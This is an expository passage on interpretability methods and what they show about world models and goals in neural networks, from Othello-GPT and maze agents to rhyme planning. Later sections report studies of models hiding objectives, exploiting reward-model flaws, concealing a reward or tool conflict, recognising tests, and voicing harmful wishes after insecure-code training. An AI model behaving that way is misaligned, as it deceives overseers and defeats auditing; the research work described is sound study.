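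*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports a more general limit. Networks that had learned Othello were trained briefly on new tasks with small sets of randomly generated answers. A network that organised what it learned by board position should apply the answer for one list of moves to other lists that lead to the same position. Networks that almost always made legal moves did not do this. They may have represented the board to predict moves without using that representation for anything else.

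It is less clear whether the network also represents the rules. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes that separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, trapping no discs, and making a move that only the opponent could make. They leave to future work whether changing these activations would make the network break a rule, so we know that the activations carry this information but not yet whether the network uses it to choose moves.

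On our working definition, it seems fair to say that the network trained on random games understands which moves are legal in Othello. It has an internal model of the board that supports reliable predictions, and the interventions show that the network uses this model. The claim doesn't extend to strategy, which random games can't teach, or to the new tasks on which the network didn't use its board model.

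### How much the inside changed the odds

Before anyone looked inside Othello-GPT, its legal moves were weak evidence of whether it tracked the board or relied on surface statistics. A network that tracked the board would make legal moves, but one with good enough surface statistics might too, so the likelihood ratio was not far from 1.

The interventions were much more informative. Suppose such edits would work this well with probability 0.8 if the network used an internal board, and 0.02 if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is then 40, which would raise a prior probability of 0.50 that the network used a board to about 0.98. The exact numbers are debatable, but it is hard to choose reasonable ones that would leave much doubt that it did.

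Yet the network remained largely unexplained. When Nanda and colleagues showed that they could edit the network's representation of the board by adding vectors to its activations, nobody had catalogued the local rules. More than half of the neurons in the layer where Singh and colleagues' method worked well still lack a good short description. Requiring a full explanation before attributing a world model to the network would therefore mean ignoring strong evidence.

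The first linear probes of Othello-GPT show how badly a failed search can mislead. Li and colleagues used a standard method, a very large supply of data and an untrained network for comparison, but the probes' error rate never fell below 20 per cent. Had they stopped there, they might naturally have reported that Othello-GPT had little or no representation of the board. Yet a linear probe could read the board almost perfectly when the pieces were labelled "mine" and "yours", which matched how the network represented them. The first probes had almost no power to detect the board because they used the labels "black" and "white", an example of the danger Nanda and colleagues call "projecting our preconceptions".

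Searching without labels does not reliably solve the problem. The sparse autoencoder, a popular tool for this, breaks activations down into features. In a 2024 report that Cao and colleagues cite, it recovered only 9 of 180 features of the Othello board. We know this was a poor result only because researchers had already found the rest with other probes.

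## Testing large language models, where the right answer is not known

Researchers who studied Othello networks could work out exactly what a correct internal model would contain. Nobody can do this for most of what people discuss with a language model. A model may give good advice about grief, but people don't agree on which states an accurate internal model of grief would have to distinguish, so researchers have no list to check the activations against. They have to decide what to look for, and they mostly look for things they already have words for. A language model also handles thousands of subjects with the same weights. It may use a representation for one task and not for another, and an edit meant to change one fact may disturb others.

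### Places and dates

Geography and history are fairly easy to test first, since we know where cities are and when people lived. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark ran the names of places, historical figures and artworks through Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta, and trained linear probes on the activations. The probes could estimate coordinates or dates for names they had not been trained on. A natural conclusion was that the models had something like a map and a timeline.

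A probe can predict cities' locations well even if the model has no internal map, though. Oslo, Trondheim, Naples and Milan lie at about 60, 63, 41 and 45 degrees north. Suppose a model represents only which country each city is in. A probe could then predict the national average, 61.5 for the Norwegian cities and 43 for the Italian ones, and account for 96 per cent of the variation in latitude, even though it would give Oslo and Trondheim the same latitude. Researchers therefore have to check how well a probe predicts location within countries, and whether the model uses the information the probe reads.

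In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic found a pattern for "France" in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and swapped it for the pattern for "China". The model then gave China's capital, language and continent in answer to questions about France. Across similar swaps with countries, months, animals and number words, the expected answer became the most probable one in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. This supports the claim that the model uses a representation of which country a question is about, but it doesn't show that the model uses coordinates.

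### Good predictions from a bad map

Location can also be read from the activations of a network whose map is badly wrong. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The real street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The journeys connected real pick-up and drop-off points by the shortest route, by slightly varied short routes, or by random wandering. The turns the networks produced were possible nearly 100 per cent of the time, and the networks usually found the shortest path between two intersections. Their activations also seemed to encode where the taxi was.

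Vafa and colleagues use a simple game to show why a high rate of legal moves proves little. Players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full, and a move is legal if its column has room. If each column can contain from 0 to 1,000 discs, all seven have room in (1,000 ÷ 1,001)⁷, or 99.3 per cent, of the possible positions. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game can't make an illegal move in those positions.

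A better test uses longer sequences of turns. Two routes that end at the same corner allow the same onward journeys, while for routes that end at different corners, some sequence of turns, possibly a long one, can follow one route but not the other. Vafa and colleagues checked whether the networks treated pairs of routes this way, and found that the networks' predictions were very far from matching the true map. The street map they reconstructed from those predictions had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The networks' route planning broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

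The paper also proves that a network whose next steps are exactly right after every possible route must have recovered the map. So the taxi networks' few errors mattered a great deal. Nobody can check every possible route, and an ordinary accuracy score does little to show where the errors are.

A year later, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* reported a similar failure with planetary orbits. A network learned to predict orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. In Newton's theory, a planet of mass m at distance r from a star of mass M feels a force of

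F = GMm/r²

where G is a constant. The researchers gave the network some further training on a small set of examples in which the right output was the force at each point of an orbit. A network that already used forces to predict orbits should have learned this easily. Instead, its answers followed a nonsensical law, which the researchers identified with a program that searches for formulas to fit a set of numbers. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), the failure persisted with a network the size of GPT-2 and as many as 20 billion tokens of training data, and the reason for it was unclear.

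Kepler predicted orbits from ellipses without knowing the law of force, so the network didn't need Newton's law to predict them either. We also don't know how reliably the test detects a variable that is there. Further training might fail to draw on it, much as the first probes of Othello-GPT failed to find the board.

These failures mainly undercut the argument that a network must have a coherent map because it predicts turns well. Suppose a network with a coherent map would predict turns this well with probability 0.95, and one with an incoherent map would do so with probability 0.80. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, so good predictions are very weak evidence of a coherent map. The taxi networks may still have understood something, since a faulty map that supports good routes on ordinary days supports some reliable prediction, though much less than a map that also works when a road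 is closed. The failures also show little about large language models, which were trained on explanations of gravity as well as descriptions of orbits. A language model might have learned Newton's law from those explanations, or only how to recite it.

### Readable but unused

A successful probe isn't enough to show that a model represents the information the probe recovers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) explains why with the example of block letters that spell a word and are thrown into a pond. Somebody with the right equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent it.

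Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, measured how far apart reading and using can be. The study covers six sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, each at eight points in its training. The tasks were narrow ones in which the model had to choose the right answer despite distractions or a misleading habit. For each model and stage, Xun measured three things:

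- how well a linear probe could read the right answer from the activations
- how well the model's own output separated right answers from wrong ones
- how much the output changed when Xun pushed the activations along the probe's direction.

The first two scores give the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes scored at least 0.99 in every model at step 1,000, the earliest point tested. The largest model's own output started at 0.524 and passed 0.9 only at the end of training, at step 143,000. So early in training, a probe could read the answer almost perfectly from the largest model, while the model's own output was little better than guessing.

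The pushes had almost no effect. Xun compared each with pushes of the same size in random directions, and in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage the difference was within two standard deviations of zero. By chance alone, we would expect about two of the 48 to fall outside that range. In four of the five that did, all within the first 2,000 steps, the pushes moved the output away from the right answer. In the fifth, the largest model at step 8,000, the push helped, but this effect had disappeared by step 16,000.

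The early backfires may partly reflect the size of the push. At step 1,000 the largest model's activations normally varied along the probe's direction by only 0.038, so a push of 1 was about 26 times the usual variation and may have put the network in a state it would never reach by itself. An oversized push can't explain the results at the end of training, when the usual variation was 2.16. A push of nearly half that size changed the answer score by only about 0.002. This was well below the measurement noise of 0.033, but even an effect as large as the noise would move a probability of 50 per cent by less than one percentage point.

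We still can't conclude that the models never used the information. A probe finds a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones, and the network may use a different direction that carries the same information. Xun tried only one kind of edit, on tasks about the form of an answer, and a repetition with two models from another family gave weaker results. But the study is a good reason not to assume that edits along a probe's direction will work elsewhere as they did in Othello-GPT, where they changed the moves as expected.

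### Turning activations into sentences

A probe answers only the question its makers thought of. Two newer tools let researchers look without choosing a question first.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. They train one copy to turn a single list of activations into a few short paragraphs of text. The other sees only the text and has to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, which the researchers score as

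share explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activations)

If the text carried no information, the second copy could at best output the mean, and the score would be 0. The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This measures how much of the activations one can recover from the text, not whether the text is true, and the explanations often contain false details. For a passage on Korean history, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims were more often right when they described broad themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred at several neighbouring words. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not reliably enough to tell whether a single claim was true.

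The first copy is also a full language model, so it might infer something from the activations that the original model never inferred. Powerful probes raise the same worry, but it is much more serious here. The method also relies more on human categories than it appears to. To get readable text at all, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began by training the first copy on summaries by another model, which they had asked to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. This training may have made the explanations sound more like a person's thoughts.

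For these reasons the researchers treat the explanations as hypotheses. In one test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a calculator tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had computed 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own figure. A separate method for tracing causes inside the network supported this.

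Researchers can also check an explanation by editing it. They told the model that it would get a reward for even numbers, and then a user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of its activations, had the second copy turn both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and random changes had less effect. This is good evidence that the explanation had captured something the model used. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and it didn't seem to recur when researchers used the model through its public interface.

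When an explanation indicates that a model has recognised a test as a test, there is no known right answer to check it against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed things that should make such recognition more or less likely, for instance by rewriting test questions to look like ordinary requests. Explanations that mentioned testing generally became rarer, as expected. This supports using the explanations to compare situations, but not treating the proportion that mention testing as a degree of confidence. In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, signs of recognition appeared less often in the tool's explanations than in the model's own written reasoning.

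### Words a model is disposed to say

The second tool, the Jacobian lens, comes from the same study as the swap of France for China. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the words the model produces, now or later in the text, and averaged this over a thousand prompts. They call the resulting table of numbers J. If h is the list of activations at some point and W is the model's usual way of turning final activations into scores for words, then, leaving out some rescaling,

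word scores = W × J × h

The top of the list shows which words the activations generally dispose the model to say, even if it says none of them here.

When researchers gave the model the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When they swapped the spider pattern for the ant pattern, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps on questions with one unspoken step produced the expected answer 54 per cent of the time in the smallest of three Claude models and 70 per cent in each of the others. Swapping the intermediate step also took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers, which counts against the possibility that the spider pattern simply contains the number 8.

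The lens can mislead in both directions. In one experiment, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
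| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whichever task the model was doing, but the last two tasks didn't depend on it. The pattern was much the same across eight passages. Anyone who looked only at the lens would have wrongly inferred that the model used the word to continue the passage.

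One can just as easily make the opposite mistake of concluding that a model lacks information because the lens doesn't show it. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right place, though no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked it how long a line was, numbers did appear, and changing them changed the answer. The model had the information in both cases, but the lens showed it only in the second.

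The lens also names only concepts that are a single token in the model's vocabulary, and it lists them in no order. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might belong to the thought that spiders have eight legs or to a question about whether they do. Some lists make no sense. The patterns the lens detects account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations, although they carry most of the effect in questions with an unspoken step. At least some of the rest is ordinary information, such as parts of speech. But a word's absence from the lens is poor evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept.

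### Asking the model

Asking a model what is going on inside it would be much easier, but to trust the answer, we need cases where somebody else already knows. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) created such cases in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They showed a model ten labelled words and either added the pattern for a concept to the activations at one word or did nothing. The text was the same either way. The model had to name the affected word's label or answer "none".

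Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters picked the right word out of ten in 54, 44 and 66 per cent of trials on average, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. The models did worse than chance when the researchers added a random pattern of the same strength, so they weren't just detecting a large disturbance. When nothing had changed, they correctly said so in 89, 63 and 88 per cent of trials. These figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the researchers had kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials.

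How much we learn from a model's report depends heavily on how we ask. The first model, Qwen, named the affected word 54 per cent of the time. If false alarms fall evenly on the ten words, it would name that same word about 1.1 per cent of the time when nothing had changed, so the likelihood ratio is about 50. When the labels were digits in a random order, the second model, LLaMA, named the right word 36 per cent of the time, but it also reported a change in 87 per cent of the trials in which there was none. On the same assumption, its likelihood ratio was only about 4.

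Zou and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. The attention step has many parts, called heads, that each bring in their own information from other positions. One or two heads in a late layer largely determine which word the model names, and a group of 32 earlier heads affects whether it names one at all. When the researchers reset the earlier group to its undisturbed state, the models often answered "none" even though the later heads still carried the location of the disturbance. So a model may fail to report a change even when parts of it contain information about that change.

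Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel question whether this counts as "introspection", arguing that such results are consistent with a general ability to detect anomalies. Zou and colleagues discuss this objection and reply that detecting an internal anomaly is introspection if the report depends on the anomaly in the right way. We can decide how far to rely on a model's reports without settling this dispute. The experiment shows that a model's reports can depend on its internal states, but noticing a pattern that somebody inserted is very different from knowing why it recommended a particular medicine.

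Gurnee and colleagues found a further limit on self-reports. They divided the pattern for each concept into the small part that their lens could read and the much larger remainder. They then asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. While it did so, they replaced one part of that concept's pattern with the same part of an alternative's. The alternative was then among the model's five most probable answers in 59 per cent of trials when they swapped the small part, and in 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder. Even an honest model might therefore be able to report only a small part of what it represents. Researchers can use its reports to decide what to test, but they still need to run the tests.

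### States with no human name

All these methods produce descriptions in words, but a model may represent some things that we have no words for. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) calls a state a *xeno-representation* if the model represents and uses a distinction for which people have no adequate concept. This resembles the "alien" concepts of Ayonrinde and Jaburi, but the paper adds that researchers could locate such a state, find out what activates it, change it and predict the effects without ever being able to say what it stands for.

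They imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch in a computer program that changes its result. We might label the feature "violated expectation". But it might ignore many other violated expectations and respond to a narrower similarity among these examples that nobody has noticed.

To show that there is room for such states, Pierucci and colleagues use a mathematical argument about cardinality, the size of infinite sets:

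1. Any property of a network's internal states corresponds to a set of states, namely those that have it.
2. If there are infinitely many possible states, there are uncountably many such sets, as Georg Cantor proved.
3. Every description is a finite string of symbols, and there are only countably many of those.
4. So some properties have no description.

Real networks store numbers with limited precision and so have only finitely many states, but a similar gap remains. A toy network of ten units, each either on or off, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, properties. An alphabet of 30 symbols gives only about 10¹⁴⁸ strings of 100 characters.

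The argument is valid, but it gives no evidence about what a trained model uses. It applies equally to an untrained network, or to the temperature of a cup of tea, which also has uncountably many possible properties if temperature varies continuously. Nearly all of these properties are arbitrary collections of values that make no difference to anything. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and say that whether trained models contain xeno-representations is an empirical question.

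Any property that a model computes can be described. The weights are a finite list of numbers, and together with the program that runs them they describe exactly which states produce which effects. That description may be 14 gigabytes long and useless to a human reader, but then the problem is to find a short, intelligible one, and Cantor's argument doesn't change that problem.

Pierucci and colleagues have a better argument, based on how researchers search for concepts in models. Researchers tend to count even methods that don't need labels as successful when people can name what the methods find, so finding few unfamiliar concepts is weak evidence that models lack them. But models learn largely from human writing, so we should expect many of their concepts to overlap with ours. A state that nobody can label might also be noise, or a familiar concept that the researchers failed to recognise.

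Even if xeno-representations exist, they would not overturn a narrow attribution that has passed a good test. If replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6, the model used a representation of the animal, whatever else was active. An attribution also doesn't have to match the model's own distinctions exactly. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, but we can still correctly say in English that a Russian speaker thinks the sky is blue.

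Unidentified states would matter more for claims about everything a model takes into account. Suppose a bank wants to say that a model turned down a loan only because of the applicant's income and debts. Finding representations of income and debt that affect the decision isn't enough, because the bank must also rule out the influence of any state that nobody has looked for or been able to name.

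## Applying the same test to goals

The bank's difficulty arises more often with claims about goals than with claims about understanding. If a network's answers about a subject stay correct through a wide range of new tests, it probably has an internal model of some part of that subject, whatever else it contains. But a network that keeps bringing about some outcome may be steering towards something else that has always accompanied it so far. The two goals produce the same behaviour in every situation anyone has tried, and can be told apart only in a situation where achieving one doesn't also achieve the other.

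### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent, here a program that chooses moves, starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin without hitting enemies or obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights to make rewarded actions more likely, and rewarded the agents only for reaching the coin. On these levels, an agent that seeks coins and an agent that runs right do equally well.

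If agents with two different goals would finish a training level with the same probability, watching an agent finish it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help us tell which goal the agent has. The ratio is still 1 after a hundred thousand such levels. Interpretationists, who think a goal is a pattern in behaviour, have this problem too, because the pattern includes what the agent would do in levels that nobody has run.

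When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that an agent with the same kind of training still got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. The coin often lies on the way, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, so the result is easy to misread as a clumsy attempt to seek coins. Suppose a real coin-seeker would get the coin 95 per cent of the time and an agent that ignores coins 55.5 per cent. If we start with a probability of 0.50 that the agent seeks coins, one success raises it only to 0.63, while one miss lowers it to 0.10.

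The agent's behaviour after the coin was moved is also consistent with other goals. The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, so Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, which favours "run right" over "reach the wall".

Internal evidence about an agent's goal has to come from whatever steers its behaviour, and looking at another part of this agent could have given the wrong answer. The agent also had a critic, a component that estimates how much reward is coming. Training uses these estimates to improve the component that chooses the moves. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. Someone who inferred the goal from these estimates would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall.

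Knowing how an agent was trained helps a little, because it shows which goals the training could have distinguished. Agents became much better at pursuing a coin when it was placed randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to produce an agent that sought them anywhere. But when training doesn't distinguish between two goals, it can be hard to guess which one the agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues rewarded another agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time.

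Behaviour may still be good evidence that an agent has some goal, even when we are wrong about which goal it has. In a small grid world, Langosco and colleagues calculated how probable an agent's route was if it was heading for some square, and if it was following an arbitrary rule for choosing moves. They found a probability of 0.9999 that an agent was goal-directed when it kept going to the place where its target used to be, the same as for an agent that went to the right place. An agent that got stuck when it started from a new square scored 0.07.

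### Cheese in a maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for a goal inside one of Langosco's agents. The agent had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three distances, including the distance to the cheese from the point where the two routes parted, predicted its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time.

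About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, each a rough map of the maze. In 11 of these grids, high values follow the cheese. The researchers replaced those 11 grids with the ones the network computes for a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. So the grids affect behaviour mostly, though not entirely, through the location of the cheese.

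Mini and colleagues then raised a single activation, out of 32,768, at a place in one grid where there was no cheese. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They scored this by the typical probability of each step along the direct path to the chosen square:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In small mazes without cheese, the average score was 0.647 when the researchers edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all 11. On a ten-step path, these scores correspond to only a 1.3 and a 2.6 per cent chance of reaching the square without a wrong step. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

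By our working definition, this network has the goal of reaching the cheese, at least some of the time, because an internal state represents where the cheese is and steers the agent there, even in mazes unlike those it was trained on. But somebody who found the 11 grids before anyone had moved the cheese might have predicted that the agent would always go to it, and that prediction would often have been wrong. To predict what an agent will do, we also need to know what other goals it has and which one takes priority.

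### Pushing boxes

The cheese grids represent the agent's destination but not its route there. Researchers have found routes in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on a network to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box from that square and in which direction. They did the same for the agent's own movements. The predicted directions usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, these paths matched its later moves more closely.

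To test whether the agent uses the paths, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| Layer edited | Agent's own route | Same, random patterns | Box's route | Same, random patterns |
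|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely between random patterns, but the probes' patterns did much better on average at every layer. The successes are good evidence of a goal as well as a plan, because the agent gave up its usual route and still got the boxes to the targets.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues read a similar network's plans without a probe. Of the network's 96 grids of activations, 59 hold future moves. When the researchers erased what these 59 grids carried over from earlier steps, the share of puzzles solved dropped by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent, and doing so to a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

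The researchers also worked out from the weights how the network makes its plans. It extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and when a path runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and cancel the last few steps. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after the researchers made the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong. They still couldn't say what 21 of the 96 grids were for, but they didn't need to know that to show that the network plans.

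### Planning a rhyme

Language models have no board on which to look for a route, so researchers have turned to rhyme, where we know roughly what a plan would contain. The best-known evidence comes from work Anthropic published in 2025, which *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When they suppressed these features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. When they inserted "green", the model wrote a line that ended in "green", although it doesn't rhyme. Maar and colleagues point out that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one model, which outsiders can't examine.

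*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for calling something a plan. The model must have an internal representation that causes it to produce a particular word later, and the same representation must cause it to write words that prepare for that word. A model might represent "Austin" early in the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", but it would have written "is" anyway, so this example meets only the first condition.

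The simplest test requires a model to prepare only one word ahead. A model that is going to call someone who handles financial records an "accountant" has to write "an" first. Among the Qwen-3 models tested, the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Switching off the features for "accountant" and similar words made "an" less likely. Where models had chosen the wrong article, making those features five times stronger made the right one much more likely.

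Couplets were harder. Hanna and Ameisen could change the final rhyme about 40 per cent of the time in the larger models by editing features for the sound of the rhyme. But the rest of the new line didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original line did. These models seem to represent the required sound without building the line around it.

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reached a more generous conclusion, that implicit planning is universal. They took the average difference between a model's activations on lines with one rhyme and on lines with another, and added it at the end of a couplet's first line. This changed the rhyme in the second line and some of the words before it. They then removed the first line and the final word from ordinary couplets and had the model fill in that word again. Every model produced words with the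 original rhyme more often than chance.

That seems too strong, given what Ma and Rui (2026) found in *Where's the Plan?*. In the larger models of three families, a probe could read the upcoming rhyme at the line break. But when they replaced the activations there with those from a couplet with a different rhyme, only one of the 14 models, Gemma-3-27B, often switched to the new rhyme. It did so 63 per cent of the time at the best layer, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 48 to 78. In nearly all the other models, replacing the activations at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme, but replacing them at the line break had almost no effect. Those models apparently go back to the word "fright" when producing a rhyme for it.

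Maar and colleagues made their edits at whichever position worked best, and the options included the last word of the first line. An edit there may simply change the word the model has to rhyme with, as if someone had rewritten the first line. Their test with the missing word avoids this problem, so the models probably prepare for their rhymes to some extent. But Ma and Rui found good evidence for a stored plan like Haiku's in only one of the models they tested, where they traced most of the effect to five attention heads using just five pairs of prompts.

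### Further ahead than a line

A model that writes a story might have a plan for where the story is going. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (October 2026) collected 2,000 stories from four models and had another model mark 23,355 important events in them. Each event changed something within a character, between characters or in the world of the story. The researchers used probes at the end of each event to try to predict which of these kinds of change the following events would bring.

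The probes beat the base rates for at least the next four events in every model. This doesn't show that the models look that far ahead, because a careful reader of the story so far could also make some good guesses. So Jung and colleagues trained similar predictors on numerical summaries of the text, without access to the model's activations. The probes did significantly better than these predictors only for the next event.

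The researchers then tried to change the stories. In a model called OLMo, pushing the activations along the direction that predicts a social event next raised the average share of social events by 17 percentage points, and pushing the other way lowered it by 24. Doubling the push had a larger effect but made some of the stories repetitive. In Gemma, whose future events were the easiest to predict, neither push controlled the events as intended, and the text often became incoherent.

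So the model whose future was easiest to read was not the one that researchers could steer. Even the success with OLMo is limited evidence of a plan, because the researchers steered the model at every word of the story, which could make the story more sociable even if there were no plan to change. Jung and colleagues say they haven't shown that the model uses this information when nobody interferes.

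### An objective that somebody hid

People who worry about AI goals are mostly thinking of something more lasting than a rhyme, such as an aim that a model pursues across many conversations without mentioning it. We can estimate how good researchers are at finding such an aim by hiding one and asking them to look for it. Anthropic did this in 2025, as described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Its researchers trained a model on documents about supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited others that it had only encountered in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

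Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective using features inside the network, searches of the training data and carefully chosen prompts. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find the objective.

Four teams is a small sample, but we can treat their results like tosses of the bent coin. If we start by assuming that every success rate is equally likely, the three successes by teams with full access suggest a rate of about 80 per cent, and the one failure by a team that could only send messages suggests about 33 per cent. Suppose the probability that a model has a hidden objective is 0.50, and that teams never report one that isn't there. If a team then finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.17 if the team had full access and to 0.40 if it could only send messages.

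These figures are probably too favourable to the first kind of search. Somebody had written the objective into the training documents, where the teams could find it, but an aim that a model picks up by accident might not appear in any document. The successful teams also had two advantages over the fourth team, so we can't tell from the result how well they would have done with the weights alone.

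### Whose goal it would be

When a model seems to have a goal, the goal may belong to the network itself or to a character the network simulates. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic argue that a language model first learns to simulate many kinds of characters, because the text it has to predict is full of them. Later training selects and refines one helpful character, which they call the Assistant. When we talk to a chatbot, we are mainly talking to this character. The Assistant has goals in the sense that a character in a novel does, and the network is more like the novel's author.

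The persona view explains some otherwise puzzling results. When researchers trained a language model to slip insecure code into its answers to ordinary requests, it also began to express a wish to harm people. This didn't happen when the training requests asked for insecure code. This view holds that training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it, and only a malicious or careless character sabotages code unasked. Researchers who looked inside one such model found that a feature controlling much of the bad behaviour was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text.

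The test also gives us a reason to distrust what models say about their own goals. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, with words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. Its training probably never rewarded making paperclips, but stories about dangerous AI often mention them.

On the rival view, the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only because that serves them. Supporters of this view draw the network as a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. In an intermediate case, a network trained to keep users talking might learn to switch to whichever character holds a user's attention, even if none of the characters cares about holding it.

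As in the coin problem, a helpful Assistant and an alien agent pretending to be helpful will say the same things for as long as the pretence is useful to the agent. To tell them apart, we could look at what the network does when it isn't playing the Assistant. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were part of a computer file. We would expect this from a program that predicts text, and it is some evidence against a strong version of the shoggoth view.

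A result from Marks and colleagues is harder to interpret. They wrote a message in which a user says a coin flip will decide between two tasks: an easy probability problem for heads, or a plan to poison a city's water for tails. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the *user's* message at the point where the coin lands. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent, whereas the same network showed no such preference before its later training. So the preference affects text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. An underlying agent could be steering the text towards the outcome it prefers, or the Assistant's character could be influencing text outside its own turns. The second seems somewhat more likely to me, since this is the preference we'd expect the Assistant to have.

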